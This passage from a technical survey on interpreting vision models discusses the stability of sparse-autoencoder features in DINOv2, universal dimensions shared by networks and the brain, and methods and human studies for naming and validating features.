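Here m is a one-to-one pairing of the features in the two dictionaries, and stability is the highest average cosine similarity that any such pairing gives. For a common type of sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv2, the stability was 0.54. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in another, where the most similar feature had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

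Fel, Lubana and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean, to a first approximation, that half the features survive and half are new. That doesn't follow from the average alone. Three pairs of features with cosines of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.04 average 0.54, as do three pairs with cosines of 0.54 each. An interpreter could confidently keep one label in the first case but none in the second.

Either way, the result means that if someone trains a separate dictionary on each of two models and half the features have no match, the models could still be identical.

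Their remedy, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, is the one behind the dictionary of 32,000 DINOv2 features, which builds each direction by averaging real embeddings. This stops the autoencoder from placing a direction where the model never produces an embedding. A relaxed version allows a small deviation:

D = WC + Λ

C holds the cluster centres, each row of W holds non-negative weights that sum to one, and Λ is the deviation, whose size is capped. On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.93 and captured 89.3% of the variation, almost as much as the ordinary version's 89.5%.

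Some of the gain may come from the set-up. The published pseudocode starts each feature at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start with the same dictionary. The features are also closer together than in the ordinary dictionary, which tends to raise the average cosine similarity of any pairing.

A test with known answers gives better evidence that the method finds something real. The team made collages of four objects drawn from a fixed set, such as different gems, and gave each dictionary as many features as there were objects. The best single feature for each object detected it in DINOv2's activity with 94% accuracy in the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 81% in the ordinary one. Archetypal dictionaries are therefore a sensible default for comparing models, although even a stable dictionary can divide a model's activity into features the model doesn't use.

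### Dimensions that networks share with the brain

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, used principal components instead of learned dictionaries. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of a network's activity they account for, and the same activity always produces the same components. Chen and Bonner examined more than 200,000 components from networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training task.

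A component's universality measures how well its value on new images can be predicted from a weighted sum of another network's activity. It is the median correlation between predicted and actual values across all the other networks. Most components scored near 0, even when the networks differed only in their starting weights, but a small group scored close to 1.

Chen and Bonner then predicted the same components from brain scans of eight people who had viewed 872 photographs. The components that networks shared were also the ones the scans predicted best, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 between universality and similarity to the brain. Components that account for more activity tend to score higher on both measures, and controlling for this lowered the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks also shared components, but these resembled brain activity much less, so the match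 with the brain depends on learning.

In the layer before the output, the 100 most universal components grouped photographs by content, such as people, sports, animals and food, while the 100 least universal showed no such grouping. This supports the idea that models and people converge on some of the same distinctions. A preliminary test also found shared components among networks trained on very different pictures, including faces, places and single objects.

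Chen and Bonner's result is weaker support for matching features, because a weighted sum can combine hundreds of units, so a component can score close to 1 even when the other network has no single feature like it. They also discarded information about where things are in the image, so their result can't show whether the networks group patches by object. Universality also depends on which networks are compared. As they point out, networks trained only to count red pixels would all share a dimension that is of little use to other networks.

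Their results also suggest caution about using similarity to the brain to measure how human-like a model is. When they reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components, its overall similarity to the brain hardly changed. A network can therefore score high because of a handful of shared dimensions, even if its other dimensions are very different.

### When a label can move to another model

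This evidence makes it reasonable to carry a feature's label from one vision model to another as a first guess, mainly for common features in models trained on similar photographs. Before relying on the label, an interpreter should check that the two features fire on the same patches of new images. Suppose a "dog's ear" feature fires on 500 patches in DINOv2, the matching candidate in the new model fires on 480, and 400 of those patches are the same. The shared patches are 80% of the DINOv2 feature's total and 83% of the candidate's.

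Whether 80% agreement is good depends on how well two dictionaries of DINOv2 agree. If they agree on 82% of patches, the new model's feature matches about as well as anyone could expect. If they agree on 98%, the gap probably reflects a difference between the models, and the label needs changing.

Features that fire on the same patches may still be different, since Olah and colleagues warn that correlation can mislead. One of DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features might fire on a lawn because a rabbit is sitting on it, while a plain grass feature in another model fires on the same patches. Removing the rabbit would tell them apart, because only the first should stop firing. For the dog's ear, useful test images would include cats' ears, toy dogs, and dogs whose ears are hidden.

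Transferred labels also cover only what the first model represents. A researcher who transferred every label from SigLIP to DINOv2 and checked each one would still have no label for the DINOv2 features that respond to converging lines.

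## Whether people can name the features of models that find objects

Step 4 of the inference is that people see objects too, so they can name the features that models use. A feature is nameable if people can describe it accurately, and in similar words, from examples of where it fires. Agreement alone is not enough. If ten people write "grass" for a feature that depends on a rabbit, an interpreter who trusts them will misread the model.

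### How a feature gets its name

An early automatic method compares the places where a unit is active with regions that already have labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied it to convolutional networks. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours. For each unit, they kept the locations with the strongest 0.5% of activations and scored the overlap with every concept:

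IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU is intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity, which Caron and colleagues used to score DINO's attention maps. M is the region where the unit is strongly active, and L is the region with the label, both added up across the images.

Suppose a unit's strongest activations cover 2,000 pixels, nearly all on dogs' heads. The label "head" covers 6,000 pixels and shares 1,600 with the unit, so its IoU is 1,600/(2,000 + 6,000 − 1,600) = 0.25. The label "dog" covers 20,000 pixels and shares 1,900, so its IoU is 1,900/20,100, or about 0.09. Bau and colleagues required a score above 0.04 and took the best label, so they would name this unit "head". Broden has no label for a dog's head, because it stores the animal and the body part separately. The required score is also low, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area.

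A second method names features by matching them to text. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP whose features respond to both pictures and words, so researchers can name each feature after the words that activate it most, chosen from a list of 98,619 words. DINOv2 cannot process text, so naming its features this way requires another model, usually CLIP, to judge which words suit the images. The names then depend on what that model detects.

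People or language models can also describe a feature in their own words. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the 25 images that activated each feature most strongly and asked what they had in common.

All these methods depend on a vocabulary. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden, even one that people would recognise. Their method labelled one unit "chequered" where people had written "windows". Free description removes the fixed list, but a describer can still use only the words and distinctions in a language. For example, DINOv2 has features that respond to a mix of depth cues, and a describer will probably name only one of the cues.

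### A name can fit every example and still be wrong

Most naming methods start from the images where a feature is most active, and researchers have usually checked the names on the same kind of image. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the problem with a "pet" unit and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

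| Proposed name | Share of firing images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that make the unit fire | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the three images that make the unit fire cannot tell "pet" from "animal", because both names fit. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo rule out "animal", but only if someone checks that the unit does not fire on them. To test 18 ways of scoring names, the team deliberately made labels too narrow or too broad. Only five reliably gave the altered labels lower scores, including IoU and the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept.

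Checking a name on every image is expensive, which helps explain why few people do it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking one name for one unit costs about $600 with three raters per image. Paid raters also made mistakes on about 13% of images, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark almost 1,300 others. The team cut the cost by choosing images likely to affect the result and by accounting for a concept's rarity when combining ratings.

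### An earlier test without words

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people understood a network's units without asking them to name what the units detect. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and others that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With natural photographs as examples, they chose correctly about 80% of the time across nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer or larger networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

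The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units. The new images were at first the ones with the most extreme activations in the collection. When the team instead took them from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply in both networks tested. People could recognise what activates a unit most strongly but had a much poorer idea of how it responds to other images.

Participants could also get the right answer by elimination. If the images that barely activate a unit all show corn, the picture without corn is more likely to be right, whatever the unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Julien Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and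 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. After subtracting the new baselines, Colin and colleagues found the reverse ranking, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own.

But the reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, and a network with a higher baseline can gain fewer points. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and the transformer about 26 of a possible 46, or about 57% each. The safest conclusion is that the old scores cannot rank networks only a few points apart. The correction covers two of the nine networks, so it does little to weaken the broader finding that scale brought no large improvement.

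### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained with labels. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models the same size as ViT-B. Developers train foundation models on very large collections of data and then adapt them to many uses.

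The team trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's last-layer patch embeddings. To compare features with similar roles, they took 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad class, and picked the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with a heatmap for each photograph showing which parts mattered.

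In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed checks on their practice trials, attention and speed.

A raw click score would not be comparable across features, because some heatmaps have one small peak and others cover half the picture. The team therefore converted the heat at the clicked point into a percentile p, the share of the picture with less heat. They then set the score to 0.5 for a click on a point of average heat, whose percentile is p_μ:

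score = 0.5 · p/p_μ, if p is below p_μ

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.9 if the heat is spread evenly enough that p_μ is 0.5. The same click scores only 0.75 if the heat is concentrated in a small area, so that p_μ is 0.8.

Under this formula, random clicking averages 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.5 for the spread-out heatmap and 0.35 for the concentrated one. The team treats 0.5 as chance, so the correction may understate the lead of models with concentrated features. The correction also doesn't account for people who click on the main object whenever they are unsure. Repeating the clicking task with uninformative examples, as the team did for the older task, would show how much that habit affects the scores.

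The descriptions were scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and small crops from the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19 on plausibility. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

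| Model | Clicking score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models of its size on clicking, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet the model came last on clicking and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Feeling sure that one understands a DINOv2 feature is therefore poor evidence that the description is right. DINOv2 also separates objects well, and a heatmap that neatly covers an animal may encourage people to believe they know what the feature represents.

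Most of the ranking stays the same when the scoring changes. When the team scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Six other image-and-text models also rated ViT-B above the four foundation models on plausibility. One of the six was a version of SigLIP, and it rated the descriptions of SigLIP's features lowest, so the scorers do not seem to favour features from related models.

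The plausibility score has the same problem that arose with the "pet" unit. It compares a description with only the strongest examples, so "animal" could score about as well as "pet". The heatmaps come from a masking test like the one that revealed DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, so they show what a feature depends on, which is not always where it fires. Given an "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits, a participant could click on the rabbit, write "rabbit" and do well on both tasks without realising that the feature does not fire on the rabbit itself.

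The choice of features may also give the supervised models an advantage. The photographs and the measure of importance both come from ImageNet classification, whose categories are things people have words for. A model trained on those labels is likely to form features that match them. DINOv2's features for depth or perspective would rarely be among the three most important for recognising a turtle. The ranking therefore applies to the features that help classify ordinary photographs, which are probably easier to name than the rest.

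### Grouping did not predict naming

Colin and colleagues found little relationship between how well a model groups patches into objects and how easily people can name its features. They measured grouping with the binding benchmark from Li and colleagues. Across the six models, binding accuracy had a correlation of 0.12 with the clicking score, 0.09 with plausibility and −0.12 with agreement.

These numbers don't support the step from objectness to nameable features, but six models are too few to rule out a relationship. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.12 across six cases is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.77 to 0.85. The finding is most useful against a strong version of step 4, in which models that group well reliably have nameable features. DINOv2 alone is a counterexample to that version.

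Accuracy at classification and segmentation did not significantly predict interpretability either, but those correlations were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for significance. More capable models could well be harder to interpret, and a study this small would probably miss it.

The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature's heatmap is concentrated in a small part of the image. The team measured it with a formula by Patrik Hoyer:

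H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, equal heat everywhere gives (2 − 4/2)/1 = 0, and all the heat in one pixel gives 1. Equal heat in two pixels gives about 0.59, whether the two are neighbours or at opposite corners.

Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A feature that marks one small spot should be easier for people to describe than one that covers half the scene. But the locality formula measures only how little of the picture is hot, regardless of whether the hot pixels are together. A second measure, meant to detect grouped pixels, had a significant correlation only with agreement.

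Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between localised activity and interpretability in individual units. Colin and colleagues used a different task and examined dictionary features instead of units, so both results could be right. The difference in interpretability between models could also come from something else that the more local models share, such as training with labels. Colin and colleagues collected responses for thousands of features, so comparing local and diffuse features within each model would be a better test than comparing the averages of six models.

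Nameable features were also more common in models that group things into broad categories much as people do. In one set of human judgements, called THINGS, people pick the odd one out of three pictures, such as a buffalo, a spider and a patch of grass. Agreement with these judgements correlated with the three scores at 0.84 to 0.85. On another set of broad comparisons, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict the scores. The study reports more than 30 correlations of this kind, so one or two would look significant by chance. The link with broad categories is therefore less secure than the link with locality.

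### Why grouping and naming come apart

A model could group patches into objects using features that people can't name. It could mark all the patches of one object with the same arbitrary code, much as a cloakroom number shows that two coats belong to the same person without describing that person, and goes to someone else the next day. Comparing codes would show which patches belong together, but a person who looked at all the patches with one particular code would find a sheep in one photograph, a bus in the next and a chair in the third.

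Even when a model's features have stable meanings, they don't need to match words for the model to group patches well. Rotating the features leaves every similarity between patches unchanged, so any method that groups patches by their similarity will produce the same mask. But the rotated features could be blends that have no name, such as "fur minus brown".

When Bau and colleagues applied such a rotation at random to the 256 units of one layer, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Sparse autoencoders are partly meant to undo this mixing, so the result alone doesn't explain DINOv2's low scores. It does show that grouping only loosely constrains what the individual features represent.

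A feature can also be easy to name but no help in separating objects. One that fires on every sheep, for example, cannot separate two sheep standing side by side. ViT-B was trained to tell categories apart but not individuals, which may be why a supervised model can have the most nameable features without being the best at binding. Similarly, a model can divide up a picture much as people do without representing the pieces as they would describe them. DINOv3 predicts well how quickly people judge whether two dots lie on one object, yet people were less successful with its features than with ViT-B's.

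### How much depends on the layer and the dictionary

Colin and colleagues studied only the last layer of each model. In the models that Li and colleagues tested, the binding signal peaked before the last layer, so earlier layers might have features that track objects more closely, and those features could be easier or harder to name. All the models except ViT-S were the same size, so the results don't show whether larger models would rank differently.

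The study used one kind of dictionary, a TopK sparse autoencoder, which here kept the 38 strongest features for each patch. The dictionaries captured 80% of the variation in DINOv2's embeddings but only 72% in ViT-B's, so more of the supervised model went untested. Unstable features do not seem to explain the ranking. When the team retrained each dictionary from a different random start and rescored only the features that reappeared, no model's clicking score moved by more than about 3 points.

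A different kind of dictionary might matter more. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared three kinds on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model caption every square. A language model then read the captions and activations for five images, proposed a name for the feature, and used the name to predict the feature's activation in ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. These are the averages for a subset of ImageNet:

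| Dictionary | DINOv2 | Supervised transformer | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| TopK | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit, which adds features one at a time | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

SigLIP ranks first with the standard dictionary and last with matching pursuit. DINOv2 beat the supervised transformer in eight of nine comparisons across three image collections and three dictionaries. Colin and colleagues found the opposite with people.

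The human study is better evidence than the language model test about what people can name. The language model worked from captions, many of its names were generic, and the team compared it with people on only two features. Half of its test images strongly activated the feature and half were random, and this way of sampling failed the checks by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng. But the low TopK scores and SigLIP's change of rank are reasons not to treat any ranking from a single dictionary as a fact about the models.

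### What to check before trusting a name

An interpreter should first ask several people to describe the feature independently. If their descriptions disagree, the feature has no settled name, however confident each person is. If they agree, the name must still predict where the feature fires on images that nobody used to choose the name.

The test images should include some that activate the feature weakly and some where the name applies but the feature might not activate. Suppose the name is "wheel" and the test set has 200 images with wheels. The feature activates on 150 images, of which 120 show wheels. The name fits 80% of the images that activate the feature, but the feature missed 80 images with wheels, so the IoU is only 120/(150 + 200 − 120), or about 0.52. If the missed images all show bicycle wheels, "car wheel" is probably a better name.

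When few photographs fit the name, a program can generate some. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a test that generates pictures for every candidate name and compares how strongly the unit responds to each set. If the "wheel" pictures produce an average activation of 6, and the averages for all the candidates run from 1 to 9, "wheel" scores (6 − 1)/(9 − 1), or about 0.63 out of 1. The test would reveal a unit that fires on photographs of cars only because they show roads, unless the generated wheels are all on roads too.

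Editing a real photograph gives more control, because everything except the named property stays the same. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched dictionary features to properties that people had labelled, such as a bird's spotted breast. They then used an image editor to change one property at a time. Features matched to the new property should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off:

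score = (average change for the added property) − (average change for the removed property)

Suppose the edit turns a plain breast into a spotted one in 100 photographs. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40 and off in 5, the first average is 0.35. If the "plain" features switch off in 30 and on in 5, the second is −0.25, and the score is 0.60.

For TopK dictionaries of CLIP on bird photographs, larger dictionaries generally matched the labels better, but their responses to the edits peaked at a small size and got much worse as the dictionaries grew. So a feature can closely match a label across thousands of photographs because of something that usually accompanies the property, such as the bird's habitat. Klotz and colleagues also found that one common measure of whether features have a single meaning barely distinguished trained dictionaries from untrained ones, so a feature's name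 still needs testing even if the feature scores well on that measure.

For a model chosen because it finds objects, the most informative image edits separate the object from its surroundings. An interpreter who has named a feature "sheep" should test it on an image of the field with the sheep removed, then on one with the sheep in a car park.
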